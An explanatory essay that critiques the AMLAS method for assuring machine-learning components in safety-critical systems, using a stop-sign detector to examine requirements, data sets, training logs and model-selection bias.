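Paterson and colleagues recognise that the team needs extra justification to show that the 0.90 threshold satisfies all three allocated requirements, but the method they describe covers only SR3. The team would calculate distances from the images in the development data and show that an IoU that violates MLR1 also violates the 1.2-metre limit.

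The safety case needs to show that an acceptable box gives an acceptable position, but that argument would show only that a bad box gives a bad position. Suppose a sign is 80 metres away and the car judges its distance from its apparent size. A correctly centred box with half the true area has an IoU of 0.5, which is the usual threshold. Its sides are 71% of the correct length, so the car would place the sign about 113 metres away, an error of 33 metres. To keep the error below 1.2 metres, the IoU would have to exceed 0.97. For a sign 16 pixels wide in the image, the width of the box would have to be correct to within about a quarter of a pixel.

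Sideways errors are less of a problem. A box of the right size still has an IoU of 0.5 when it is off by a third of its width, which is 25 centimetres for a sign 75 centimetres wide. So whether MLR1 can support SR3 depends on how the car turns boxes into positions, and on an IoU threshold that MLR1 does not specify. Some benchmarks use 0.5, while others average the results over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which makes a score of 0.90 far harder to reach.

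The safety case claims SR1, SR2 and SR3, but evidence for MLR1 does not establish any of them. A detector with 90% recall could still be safe. Pai calculated the same figure, and a good filter might compensate for the missed detections. But Hawkins and colleagues warned in 2021 that relying too much on a single measure can produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria and still behave in unintended ways. The 2025 paper repeats that safety rarely depends on a single threshold, and lists precise metrics for ML safety requirements as an open question.

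A simple fix is to measure what the allocated requirements describe. At the confidence threshold the car will use, recall should be at least 95% for signs within 80 metres, the detector should report a sign in fewer than 1% of frames that contain none, and the estimated position should be accurate to within 1.2 metres. A limit on consecutive misses would cover a sign that the detector misses in every frame. Average precision would still help developers compare candidate models before choosing a confidence threshold.

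### Deriving the figures from the hazard

In the York paper *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) attempt this more direct route for a camera system that keeps a car in its lane on an American highway. They begin with a requirement that the car stay within its safe area, with a probability of failure below one in 100 million per hour. From this they derive that the estimate of the car's sideways position must not be wrong by more than 66 centimetres for more than 143 consecutive frames. The requirements on the model include a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995. Each requirement on the component follows a template with places for the operating context, measure, threshold, number of frames and permitted probability of failure.

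The limit on consecutive frames improves on SR1, because it takes a long run of errors to move a car out of its lane. The accuracy requirement is less convincing. Shahbeigi and colleagues calculate that the model needs an accuracy of at least 0.973, then adopt 0.889, which raises the permitted error rate from 2.7% to 11.1%. They justify the change by citing other safeguards in the car and the results of validation, but do not show how much each contributes.

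The requirement for position also contains a mistake, because it limits the mean squared error to 0.66 metres. Squared error is measured in square metres, and a mean of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of about 81 centimetres, more than the 66 centimetres the car can tolerate. A reader can find such problems because the study links each requirement to the one above it, whereas the stop-sign example has no chain of figures to check.

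### The robustness requirement

MLR2 requires the detector to satisfy MLR1 as six features of the environment vary:

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration of the sign | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

Domain experts choose the features and their ranges, and the team has to justify the choice. The table gives no measurement for "high" fog or "severe" damage, so two teams could test very different conditions and both report that they met MLR2. Fog defined by visibility in metres would be easier to check.

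MLR2 requires an average precision of 0.90 "over" these features, which could mean in every combination or on average across all of them. Suppose heavy fog affects 5% of the signs in the test. A detector that finds none of those signs, finds 95% of the others and makes no false reports has an average precision of just over 0.90, so it passes if the requirement applies to the average. If the requirement applies to every combination, the detector must reach 0.90 in each of 1,728 combinations, and the team needs enough pictures of every one.

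The table also leaves out camera faults, although Hawkins and colleagues count sensor failure among the variations that robustness should cover. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) offers a systematic way to add them. The method starts from an existing list of 30 factors that degrade a car's camera, such as a scratched lens, a loose mounting or distortion from the windscreen. Sensor and safety engineers would select the factors that matter, give each a few possible states and rule out combinations that cannot occur. The paper's example sorts the factors into five groups, which produce 252 situations. Combining the groups would produce more than 80 million, and a way to choose the critical ones is left to future work.

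The same researchers argue that AMLAS should stop separating performance from robustness and attach a defined set of conditions to every performance requirement. The stop-sign example supports them. MLR1 alone does not specify the conditions in which the detector must reach 0.90, and it adds nothing if the detector must reach 0.90 in every combination in the table, since those include a clear day with an undamaged sign.

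### Validating the requirements

A team should discover such problems in Activity 4, when it checks whether the ML safety requirements preserve the intent of the allocated ones and records the results as artefact [J]. Hawkins and colleagues describe two common methods. In a review, domain experts read the documents and judge whether a model that met the requirements would make the system safe. In a simulation, engineers build a system that obeys the requirements and observe what happens in a set of driving scenarios.

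A review could catch the counterexample to SR1 if one of the experts understood average precision well enough to look for it. A road safety expert might not, and a machine learning developer might accept 0.90 as a good score.

Simulation gives firmer evidence, but many detectors satisfy MLR1, and the result depends on which one the engineers simulate. A detector with 90% recall might miss frames at random, and then the car would almost always detect the sign in time. Another with the same recall might miss every frame of one sign in ten, and the car would drive past those signs. Simulating only the first would make a poor requirement look sound, so the engineers should look for the most dangerous detector that the requirement permits.

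*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses a simulated braking system to test a framework for writing requirements. In the system, a trained pedestrian detector triggers a conventional brake controller. The framework treats each failure as a mismatch between what people expect of the system, what they assume about its surroundings and how it behaves. This suits Activity 4, because a collision in the simulator may reveal a bad requirement as well as a bad model.

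### The requirements argument

In Activity 5 the team fits its results into the requirements pattern. For the stop-sign detector, the five claims are:

| Claim | What the team asserts | Support |
|---|---|---|
| G2.1 | The development of the model satisfies SR1, SR2 and SR3 | G2.2 and G2.3 together |
| G2.2 | The model satisfies MLR1 and MLR2 | G2.4 and G2.5 |
| G2.3 | MLR1 and MLR2 are a valid development of SR1, SR2 and SR3 | The validation results [J] |
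| G2.4 | The model satisfies its performance requirement, MLR1 | The verification argument |
| G2.5 | The model satisfies its robustness requirement, MLR2 | The verification argument |

Two justifications accompany the claims. In J2.1, the team explains how it translated real-world ideas into measurements on the model and identifies any allocated requirement it could not fully translate. In J2.2, it explains why it chose its validation method.

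With the detector that finds only 90% of signs, G2.4 is true and G2.1 is false, so the error must be in G2.3. G2.3 has the least support in the pattern, with only one set of results and one justification. A team could strengthen it by dividing it into three claims, one for each allocated requirement. For each claim, the team would look for a detector that satisfies MLR1 but violates the requirement. Shahbeigi and Hawkins recommend a similar approach called a satisfaction argument, which is a structured explanation of how the design meets a particular requirement.

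Some researchers go further and use mathematical proof. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses perception contracts, which specify the set of outputs that a perception system may give in each state of the vehicle. The real system's outputs must stay within this set, at least in a stated part of the environment, and the vehicle must remain safe whichever permitted output it receives. These two conditions closely match G2.2 and G2.3, but the second requires a proof that covers every permitted output. For the stop-sign detector, the proof would fail if the contract permitted the detector to miss a sign all the way to the junction.

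Without such a proof, the team might not find a mistake in G2.3 until Stage 6, when it checks the installed component against SR1, SR2 and SR3 again. By then, the team would have collected its data and trained its model to meet the wrong target.

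## Stage 3: assuring the data

In Stage 3, the team turns its ML safety requirements into requirements on the data, builds three data sets, checks them and argues that they are good enough. For the stop-sign detector, this means deciding which signs the developers need pictures of, and in what conditions, to have a chance of meeting MLR1 and MLR2.

### Defining the data requirements

In Activity 6, the team writes the data requirements, artefact [L]. They must cover four properties:

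- **Relevance** is how closely the data match the environment and the system in which the model will work.
- **Completeness** is how fully the data cover the conditions that the robustness requirement lists.
- **Accuracy** is how faithfully the data, including the labels, represent what was in front of the camera.
- **Balance** is how evenly the samples are spread across the classes, such as kinds of road sign, and across other features that matter.

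Ashmore and colleagues distinguish balance, which concerns the data set on its own, from completeness, which compares the data set with the intended operating environment. A set with 1,000 pictures of every sign is balanced, but it is incomplete if all the pictures were taken in sunshine.

Paterson and colleagues give five requirements for the stop-sign detector, with examples of the evidence a team might offer:

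| Property | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | DR1: All images sufficiently represent those from the car's own camera | The camera is different, but its performance is comparable and its resolution identical |
| Relevance | DR2: All road signs in the images are signs found on UK roads | The images come from Germany, so the team removes those with irrelevant signs |
| Accuracy | DR3: Each bounding box contains the whole stop sign, including any hidden part | The labellers had training, and the team checked a random sample of boxes |
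| Balance | DR4: There are equal numbers of samples for each sign in the Highway Code | The team merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and dropped surplus speed-limit signs |
| Completeness | DR5: The samples represent each viable combination of the features in the robustness table | The team mapped the images to the table and added synthetic images where heavy rain was scarce |

The team also writes a justification report, [M], explaining why data that meet these requirements would be enough to build a model that meets the ML safety requirements. Hawkins and colleagues expect the report to draw on expert review and statistical analysis.

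A good review of DR1 to DR5 would find that none of them calls for pictures without road signs. This omission is serious because SR2 limits how often the detector may report a stop sign that isn't there. A team could meet all five requirements without a single picture of an empty road or a red advertising board. The team needs a sixth requirement that specifies how many such pictures to include and which lookalikes they should show.

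### Building the three data sets

In Activity 7, the team generates the development data [N], the internal test data [O] and the verification data [P]. The development data include what machine learning developers usually call the training and validation sets. Developers fit the model's parameters to the training set and compare settings on the validation set. They then use the internal test data to check whether a candidate model is suitable for release.

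The people who gather the verification data aim instead to find realistic ways to make the model fail. They don't share these data with the developers, who could otherwise train a model that handles the pictures in the set but fails on similar ones.

The camera records each sign in many frames, so splitting the frames at random will put near-identical pictures of one sign in both the development data and the internal test data. A model that has merely memorised that sign will then score well. Keeping all the pictures of a sign in one data set prevents this.

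Generating the data usually involves three kinds of work:

- **Collection.** The team gathers new data or reuses an existing set. If the pictures come from an experimental version of the car, the team has to explain why the differences don't matter.
- **Preprocessing.** The team puts the data into a form that the training algorithm can use, for example by adding labels or scaling pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1. It may also fill in missing values. Hawkins and colleagues cite clinical data sets that lack 30% to 80% of their values, and give the example of estimating a patient's missing blood pressure from age.
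- **Augmentation.** The team adds samples that it would be too dangerous, expensive or difficult to collect. It can alter existing samples, for example by rotating X-rays slightly, or use a simulator. An alteration must leave the label true. Mirroring pictures of German roads would put the traffic on the British side, but it would also reverse the lettering on the stop signs.

The team records its decisions and the reasons for them in the data generation log, [Q]. If it uses a simulator, it should record the settings too, so that others can reproduce the images.

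### German pictures for a British car

In Activity 8, the team checks all three data sets against the data requirements. In the validation results, [S], the team must report on each property and justify every discrepancy.

The example uses German pictures, although Ashmore and colleagues had used a data set of only German signs to illustrate data that would not be relevant to UK roads. Removing the irrelevant signs satisfies DR2 as written, but it doesn't add any missing British signs. German and British stop signs are both red octagons with the word STOP, so the pictures have some value for this detector. But Zhao, Qi and colleagues warn in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) that models often perform much worse outside the region they were trained for, even on nominally identical signs.

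Zhao and colleagues also list the available data sets, and their sizes show why a team might look abroad. A widely used German set has 51,839 images in 43 classes, while the British set on their list has 2,217 images in eight. A team that trains on German images should at least test on British ones, to measure how much the difference between them matters.

The evidence for DR1 is also thin. Two cameras with the same resolution can give quite different views of a sign if one is on the roof and the other is behind the windscreen. Hawkins and colleagues address this in their own example of a relevance requirement, which specifies representative sensor positioning.

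### How accurate the labels need to be

DR3 sets a minimum size for each labelled box but no maximum, so a box around the entire picture would comply. In their pedestrian example, Hawkins and colleagues allow boxes to be up to 10% too wide and 10% too tall. If every box were that much too large and a detector learned to copy them, a car that judged distance from apparent size, without correcting for the error, would estimate that a sign 80 metres away was about 73 metres away. That is an error of about 7 metres, and SR3 allows only 1.2.

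The evidence for DR3 also has gaps. Paterson and colleagues describe training the staff to label partially hidden vehicles, but the requirement is about signs. They also don't give the size of the random sample. An error-free random sample of about 300 boxes would be good evidence that fewer than 1% are wrong overall, because a 1% error rate would produce such a sample only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But errors probably cluster among half-hidden signs, so the team should sample those separately. It should also check whole pictures, because checking existing boxes cannot reveal a sign that nobody labelled.

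The way labellers settle disagreements can matter as much as their training. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists produced the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote.

### Counting the combinations

To illustrate completeness, Hawkins and colleagues use a system that recognises 43 kinds of road sign. They divide the time of day into seven periods, the weather into seven types and the amount of the sign that is hidden into eight levels, which gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A data set the size of the German road sign data set would have about three pictures of each combination, even if they were spread evenly.

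The stop-sign detector's robustness table has three features with four levels each and three features with three levels each, which gives 1,728 combinations (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3). With 43 kinds of sign, there would be 74,304. The table treats rain and fog as separate features, so a picture can show both, whereas the 2021 example allows only one type of weather at a time.

Counting pictures for each feature separately can miss most of the empty combinations. No feature in the table has more than four levels, so four well-chosen pictures could include every level of every feature and still leave 1,724 combinations empty. A count of single features would show the shortage of heavy rain that Paterson and colleagues report, but it could miss that the dataset has no pictures of damaged signs in fog at night.

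A team can also check smaller groups of features. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) defines combinatorial coverage as the proportion of possible *t*-way interactions that appear in a data set. With *t* = 2, the stop-sign table contains 183 pairs of values, such as heavy rain with a severely damaged sign. Covering every pair takes at least 16 pictures, and covering every group of three takes at least 64. Both targets are manageable, but they fall well short of DR5, and a model is unlikely to learn much from a single picture of each combination.

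Pictures collected during ordinary driving will not fill the table. Suppose that 2% of stop-sign pictures show heavy rain, 25% are dark, 2% show a half-hidden sign and 1% show a severely damaged sign. If these features are independent, one picture in a million will have all four.

DR5 requires only "viable" combinations, but Paterson and colleagues do not define "viable". The strictest reading would exclude only physically impossible combinations, and even that takes judgement. For example, ruling out glare in the dark would remove 432 combinations, but this is valid only if "glare" means sunlight, because headlights can dazzle a camera at night. A looser reading would also exclude rare combinations, for which the developers have the least evidence.

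Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a stricter rule for aviation. Engineers may remove a combination only if they can prove that it is infeasible or not critical to safety, and they keep any they are unsure about. They need the certification authority's agreement to exclude combinations because they are improbable. They then list every combination that the data do not cover.

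The researchers applied the rule to a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Their 1.97 million rows of simulation data covered only 6,455 of 192,000 combinations, or 3.4%. After the exclusions, 76,416 combinations remained, and the data covered 2.6% of them. Nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, but the result shows that a large data set can still miss most combinations.

They excluded aircraft that are moving apart vertically as non-critical, which is questionable because a wrong instruction from the system could bring the aircraft back together. Similarly, a road without a stop sign can be critical, because the car could brake if the detector wrongly reports a sign there.

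The team has to justify any gaps that remain in the data. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a data set with no images of half-hidden 40 mph signs in light rain early in the morning. They accept that cost and practicality cause gaps, since nobody can reasonably film a child running in front of a fast car. But the team has to show why the gap doesn't make the system unsafe, as well as explain why the images are missing.

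Results from harder conditions can help predict how the detector will perform in untested ones. If it finds 40 mph signs that are 60% hidden in heavy rain, it will probably find them when they are half hidden in light rain at the same hour. This reasoning doesn't work for the most extreme combinations, because there are no harder ones to test. Ashmore and colleagues recommend looking for large empty regions in the data, and say that the system should generally detect when an input comes from the middle of one. A car could then slow down.

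### Synthetic rain

If the team adds synthetic images to meet DR5, it must show that they also meet DR1 by representing what the car's camera will capture. Comparing the specifications of two cameras doesn't show whether software renders rain realistically. Hawkins and colleagues require the team to identify how the simulation differs from reality and to show that the differences are not material to safety.

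Some of the differences are easy to see. Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026) note in *Rain Beyond Streaks* that most existing methods draw streaks of rain but leave out puddles and reflections. A detector trained on such images would have no examples from which to learn to ignore a stop sign reflected in a wet road. Their method adds reflections, puddles and fog. In a survey of 77 people, about 61% of the realism ratings for its images were four or five out of five.

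*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) argues that even when synthetic scenes look realistic to people, this does not prove that a perception system relies on the same evidence in them as in real scenes. For example, if the team adds synthetic rain only to pictures of stop signs, the model may learn to use the streaks to identify stop signs. The team can reduce this risk by adding the same rain to pictures of other signs and of empty roads.

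Detectors trained on synthetic images often perform significantly worse on real ones, according to *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026). *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026) points out that a team generally cannot judge whether a particular synthetic data set helps by looking only at the simulator's output. The team needs real data for comparison. This is awkward for the stop-sign team, which used synthetic rain because it had too few real pictures.

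Those few pictures of real rain are probably best kept for testing. The developers can then train one model with the synthetic rain and another without it, and compare the two on the real pictures. If the only heavy rain in the tests comes from the same software as the training images, a detector could pass by learning how that software draws rain.

### Balanced classes and real roads

DR4 requires equal numbers of each sign. The evidence departs from this because the team merged the wildlife warnings into one class, which changed the list of signs. This probably does not harm a stop-sign detector, but the team should amend DR4 rather than report it as met.

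A dataset with equal classes can still be imbalanced in other ways. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model from the AI company DeepMind for detecting acute kidney failure. 93.6% of its training data came from men. They say the data requirements should have specified a balance between the sexes.

A harder problem is that British drivers meet far more give way signs than stop signs. Suppose there are 49 give way signs for every stop sign, and a stop sign is three times as likely as a give way sign to produce the blurred shape the camera captures. In a data set with equal numbers of both signs, the probability that the shape is a stop sign is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, but on the road it is 3/(3 + 49), or about 6%.

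A model trained on balanced data will therefore tend to report too many stop signs, which makes SR2 harder to meet, while one trained on data in road proportions will tend to dismiss doubtful stop signs, which makes SR1 harder to meet. A sensible compromise is to train on balanced data, then use data in road proportions to set the confidence threshold and measure the rate of false reports. Developers can also give rare classes more weight during training, but Ashmore and colleagues warn that this can be ineffective for deep networks that train for a long time.

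The same conflict affects the weather. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, measure how well data match the expected conditions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*))

Here *P*(*x*) is the expected share of condition *x* and *Q*(*x*) is its share in the data. A perfect match scores zero, and the researchers suggest treating 0.5 or more as a failure, though this is not a regulatory limit. Suppose the road has no rain 85% of the time, light rain 10%, medium rain 4% and heavy rain 1%. A data set with equal shares of these four conditions scores 0.84 and fails.

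If the data matched the proportions found on the road, a set of 10,000 stop-sign pictures would include only 100 with heavy rain. The robustness table has 432 combinations that involve heavy rain, so at least 332 of them would have no pictures. The team needs different mixtures of data for different purposes, so its data requirements should specify the mixture for each data set.

### The data argument

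In Activity 9, the team completes the data pattern. Its main claim, G3.1, is that the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient. Two claims support it:

- **G3.2:** The data requirements are sufficient to make it possible to develop a model that satisfies the ML safety requirements. The evidence is the justification report [M].
- **G3.3:** The data satisfy the data requirements. This divides into claims about relevance (G3.4), completeness (G3.5), accuracy (G3.6) and balance (G3.7), each supported by the validation results [S]. The data generation log [Q] provides the context.

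The team must also justify its choice of these four types of requirement. The drawing in the 2025 paper labels G3.2 and G3.3 as G2.2 and G2.3, which the requirements pattern uses for different claims.

As written, G3.3 applies to all three data sets. But Paterson and colleagues say that verification data need not be balanced or complete, because they should contain more than the usual share of difficult cases. A good verification set would violate DR4, so the completed argument would contain a false claim. To avoid this, the team should state which data sets each requirement applies to.

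G3.2 is weaker than it looks, because it requires only that someone could build a satisfactory model from such data. Under the higher standard on the University of York's *Sufficiency of training data* page, the training data must ensure that the trained algorithm will satisfy its safety requirements. No data set can guarantee that. The AMLAS wording is easier to defend, but it is very hard to disprove, because even if ten models trained on the data all miss signs in fog, the team can still argue that another model would detect them.

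The team could make the claim more informative by training the same kind of model on a quarter, half and all of its foggy pictures, then testing each version on the same real pictures of fog. If the share of missed signs falls from 20% to 12% to 8%, the detector would probably benefit from more foggy pictures. If the share stays at 8%, more pictures of the same kind are unlikely to help, and the team should look for the fault in the labels, the variety of the pictures or the model.

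## Stage 4: assuring how the model is trained

In Stage 4, developers train candidate models on the development data, test them on the internal test data and select one as the ML model, [V]. They keep a model development log, [U], and use it to argue that their development process was sound.

### Choosing and training a model

Activity 10 begins with choosing the type of model. Hawkins and colleagues suggest decision trees for predicting the course of an illness from a few measurements. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple tests that a clinician can follow. Camera images need a model that can find its own features, so Paterson and colleagues choose YOLO for the stop-sign detector. YOLO is a neural network design already used in autonomous driving, which is a good reason to try it but doesn't show that a YOLO model will meet this car's requirements.

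The training algorithm sets the model's parameters, which in a neural network are usually millions of numerical weights. Developers set the hyperparameters, which control the training, including how far the algorithm adjusts the weights at each step. In *2.3.2 Sufficiency of the learning process*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson find no clear consensus on how to tune hyperparameters. Developers may keep the software's default values, follow published advice, use trial and error or have another algorithm search for good values.

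A model overfits when it matches the details of its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. Hawkins and colleagues mention several remedies. In cross-validation, developers repeatedly train on most of the development data and test on the rest. In early stopping, they end training before the model starts to learn noise. They can also add a penalty for complexity, for instance for each neuron, so that the algorithm favours a simpler network.

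Training a large network from scratch is expensive, so developers often start from the weights of an existing model, which is called transfer learning. Paterson and colleagues start the stop-sign detector from a network that worked in an autonomous truck. They reason that trucks and cars encounter similar scenes, so the old weights should be close to the ones the car needs, and training will be faster without compromising safety.

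The similarity of the scenes is better evidence that training will be faster than that the component will be safe. A truck's camera may sit a metre higher than a car's and view signs from a different angle, and a truck that mostly drove on motorways would have recorded few stop signs. Further training might compensate for these differences, but the team would have to measure whether it did.

The truck's model could also have learned from pictures that the car's team later uses as test data, since both teams might draw on the same public collection. This would be data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the development process. The detector would then score well partly because it had already been trained on the test pictures and their labels.

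### A useful log entry

Hawkins and colleagues require developers to document and justify every key decision, including their choice of software tools, and to explain how it affects the model's performance or robustness. One of their sample entries reports that training ended when the loss had stayed within *ε* for 10 iterations, to avoid overfitting. The entry doesn't give a value for *ε* or specify which data the loss came from. If it came from the training set, a steady loss would not rule out overfitting, because a model can fit its training set well and still fail on new pictures.

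For the truck's model, an entry that says only "similar driving scenes, faster training" would give a reviewer nothing to check. The following entry, with invented details and figures, would be more useful:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Start from version 3 of the truck's detector |
| Reason | Similar roads; training takes four days instead of 19 |
| Alternative tried | The same network, trained from random weights on the same data |
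| Overall result on the validation set | The truck start misses the sign in 3.1% of frames, the random start in 3.4% |
| Result for signs beyond 60 metres | The truck start misses 9%, the random start 6% |
| Known difference | The truck's camera is 1.2 metres higher |
| Leakage check | The team found 212 of the truck's training images in the internal test data and removed them |
| Next step | Add pictures of distant signs and repeat the comparison |

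The result for distant signs is the most valuable line in the entry because it is evidence against the decision. The truck's model does better overall but worse on distant signs, where the car most needs early detection. The entry also shows a check that the developers cannot complete themselves. They are not allowed to see the verification data, so whoever holds those data must look for the truck's images in them.

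The same standard should apply to combinations of techniques. Paterson and colleagues suggest improving the detector with mix-up, which blends pairs of training images, and with a schedule that changes the size of the training steps. They require evidence that a new combination does not make the individual techniques less effective. For example, blending images and also adding synthetic fog might make signs too faint to learn from. Developers could check this by training the model with each technique alone and then with both.

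### Choosing between the candidates

In Activity 11, developers test each candidate on the internal test data and record the internal test results, [X]. If no candidate meets the ML safety requirements, the team returns to Stage 3 or Stage 2. Developers can rarely tell from a failed test what to change in a neural network, whereas they can often trace a failure in ordinary software to a line of code. The log may help by showing what earlier changes did.

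Several candidates often pass. Paterson and colleagues propose plotting each candidate's missed detections against its false detections and choosing a Pareto-optimal model, meaning one that no other candidate beats on one kind of error without doing worse on the other. This compares candidates better than average precision does, because it uses the errors that SR1 and SR2 limit. It leaves out SR3, the limit on position errors, which the team would have to check separately.

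Suppose four candidates meet SR1's limit of 5% missed frames and SR2's limit of 1% false reports. The car records 30 frames a second and passes six stop signs an hour, each visible within 80 metres for 180 frames, so 1% of its 108,000 hourly frames contain a sign. All the figures for the candidates are invented:

| Candidate | Missed, where there is a sign | False reports, where there is none | Missed frames per hour | False frames per hour |
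|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | 0.9% | 22 | 962 |
| B | 3.0% | 0.5% | 32 | 535 |
| C | 4.5% | 0.3% | 49 | 321 |
| D | 3.5% | 0.6% | 38 | 642 |

The team can discard D, because B makes fewer errors of both kinds. A, B and C are all Pareto-optimal, so the team has to weigh the harms. If a missed frame is *r* times as harmful as a false one, the total harm per hour is

*H* = *r* × (missed frames) + (false frames).

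C has the lowest total if *r* is below about 13, B if it is between 13 and 40, and A if it is above 40. At *r* = 20, the totals are about 1,394 for A, 1,183 for B and 1,293 for C, so the team would choose B.

The choice also depends on how common stop signs are. If the team tested on equal numbers of frames with and without signs and forgot to correct for this, A would score much better at *r* = 20. Any value of *r* is also hard to justify for single frames, because one missed frame does almost no harm but a long run of them can cause a crash. The team could compare the candidates better by running each one's output through the car's braking software and counting the missed and needless stops.

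Hawkins and colleagues describe a similar choice between five models that sort objects into ten classes. All five exceed the minimum accuracy for every class, but each does best on a different class, and the best choice may change when the car moves from the country into a city. They also cite a system that refers patients with retinal disease, where classifying an urgent case as needing only observation is worse than doing so with a semi-urgent case. The developers compared the system with eight specialists on the same cases. The system misclassified 13 urgent cases as routine, while one of the specialists misclassified 20. Such a comparison gives the team an outside standard for deciding how many errors of each kind to accept.

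### Why the winner looks better than it is

Luck affects every test score, so a team that picks the highest of many scores tends to pick a lucky one. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) illustrates this with 50 candidate models that all have a true accuracy of about 86%. When all 50 are tested on the same 200 cases, the best scores 92%. Although calculated correctly, that score overestimates how well the winner will do on new cases.

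With 200 cases, the standard error of each score is √(0.86 × 0.14/200), or about 2.5 percentage points. The highest of 50 independent scores will usually be a little more than two standard errors above the true value of 86%, at 91% or 92%.

The effect could let a stop-sign detector that doesn't meet SR1 pass the test. Suppose every candidate finds the sign in 94% of frames, while SR1 requires 95%. On a test of 1,000 independent frames, each candidate has about a 10% chance of scoring 95% or more. If the developers test 20 candidates and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 88%.

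Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that developers can overfit when selecting a model, as well as when training one, if the selection score is noisy. More recent experiments have produced different results on how much this matters in practice. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the effect on 2,047 tabular data sets using AUC, a score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation of two classes. Choosing a model by its test results raised the reported AUC by 0.04 on average, and choosing the best-scoring of ten random starting points raised it by about the same amount. The effect of choosing among starting points disappeared in data sets of 5,000 samples.

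Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, are less worried. They trained 36,000 models on image and language tasks and compared tuning on the test data with tuning on separate data. On a well-known set of small photographs, the two methods gave the same test score in 48% of runs, nearly always because they picked the same settings. Tuning on the test data did inflate scores, but usually by less than the ordinary variation between runs, and it barely changed the ranking of the models.

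Those results are reassuring about which candidate to choose, but AMLAS also requires the chosen candidate to pass a fixed limit. Roth warns that where deployment depends on such a limit, an inflation of 0.04 can lead a team to deploy a model that does not meet it. But models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes, so 20 candidates would probably give the team fewer than 20 independent chances. The risk for the stop-sign detector is therefore smaller than 88%, though nobody can say by how much without knowing how far the errors overlap.

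AMLAS doesn't deal clearly with the reuse of internal test data. It forbids developers to use these data in creating a candidate model, and describes exposing them to the development process as leakage. But it also expects developers to repeat the training and testing many times to find the best model. In one example, developers look at the test images a model got wrong, notice that many show bright sunlight, and collect more images like them. This is sensible engineering, but it means that the test data influence the next model.

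A team can avoid most of the inflation by comparing candidates on the validation part of the development data, or by cross-validation, and then using the internal test data only once, on the selected model. If the team changes the model because of the result, it needs fresh test data. Where this is too expensive, the team should at least log how many candidates it tested and how many times it used each test set. Independent verification in Stage 5 gives further protection, because the developers did not choose their model by its score on the verification data.

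### Three claims and one log

In Activity 12, the team fills in the learning pattern. It contains six claims, since the numbering skips G4.4:

| Claim | What the team asserts | Support |
|---|---|---|
| G4.1 | The development of the model is sufficient | G4.2 and G4.3 |
| G4.2 | The selected model satisfies the ML safety requirements on the internal test data | Internal test results [X] |
| G4.3 | The development approach is sufficient | G4.5, G4.6 and G4.7 |
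| G4.5 | The type of model is appropriate | Model development log [U] |
| G4.6 | The model's parameters are appropriate | Model development log [U] |
| G4.7 | The development process is appropriate | Model development log [U] |

The context for the argument includes the constraints on the model, such as its cost and the computing power available in the car. The team must also justify its belief that the internal test results are good enough to support G4.2. That justification would be the natural place to disclose how many candidate models the team tested.

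The bottom three claims do not support G4.3 independently, because they all rest on a single log that the developers wrote about their own work. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) cites research on why even diverse evidence need not give independent support, and this evidence is not diverse. If the developers reconstructed the log from memory after choosing the model, all three claims would be weaker. Records that the training software produces automatically would help, as would a second team that follows the log and checks whether it gets a model with similar scores. The second team would not get an identical model, because training involves chance.

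G4.6 is also difficult because Hawkins and colleagues ask for the reasons behind the model's parameters, but a developer can give reasons only for the hyperparameters. The training algorithm sets the weights, and no one can explain why a particular weight has its value. A reviewer of conventional software can read the program and compare it with the log, but a reviewer of a neural network may read about a careful process and still not know what the model has learned. The University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* acknowledges that learned models can be hard to analyse because they lack explainability.

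AMLAS can reasonably reply that the log is only meant to support confidence in the model, and that the verification argument has to show that the model meets its requirements. The quality of the documentation does not determine whether the detector passes the verification tests.

As with the data argument, though, a reviewer has to rely more on the log where verification tests are sparse, and a log is more useful for finding reasons to doubt a model than for ruling them out. It can show that the selected model was the 200th candidate, or that the truck's model had trouble with distant signs, but a lack of such entries may mean only that nobody looked.

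### AMLAS-RL: learning by trial and reward

In reinforcement learning, the model is a policy, which chooses an action for each state the agent finds itself in. Developers influence the agent's behaviour mainly through the reward function, the formula that calculates its rewards. Imrie and colleagues adapted AMLAS to this kind of learning in AMLAS-RL, keeping the six stages but changing most of them:

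| Stage | What changes in AMLAS-RL |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Nothing |
| 2. Requirements | The team judges sequences of actions rather than single outputs, and identifies safety requirements that conflict with the agent's goal |
| 3. Data management | Plans for training, internal testing and verification replace the three data sets |
| 4. Model learning | Developers design the reward function and record it in the log |
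| 5. Verification | A separate team follows the verification plan and looks for unsafe behaviour that the reward does not reveal |
| 6. Deployment | The log of erroneous behaviour covers sequences of states |

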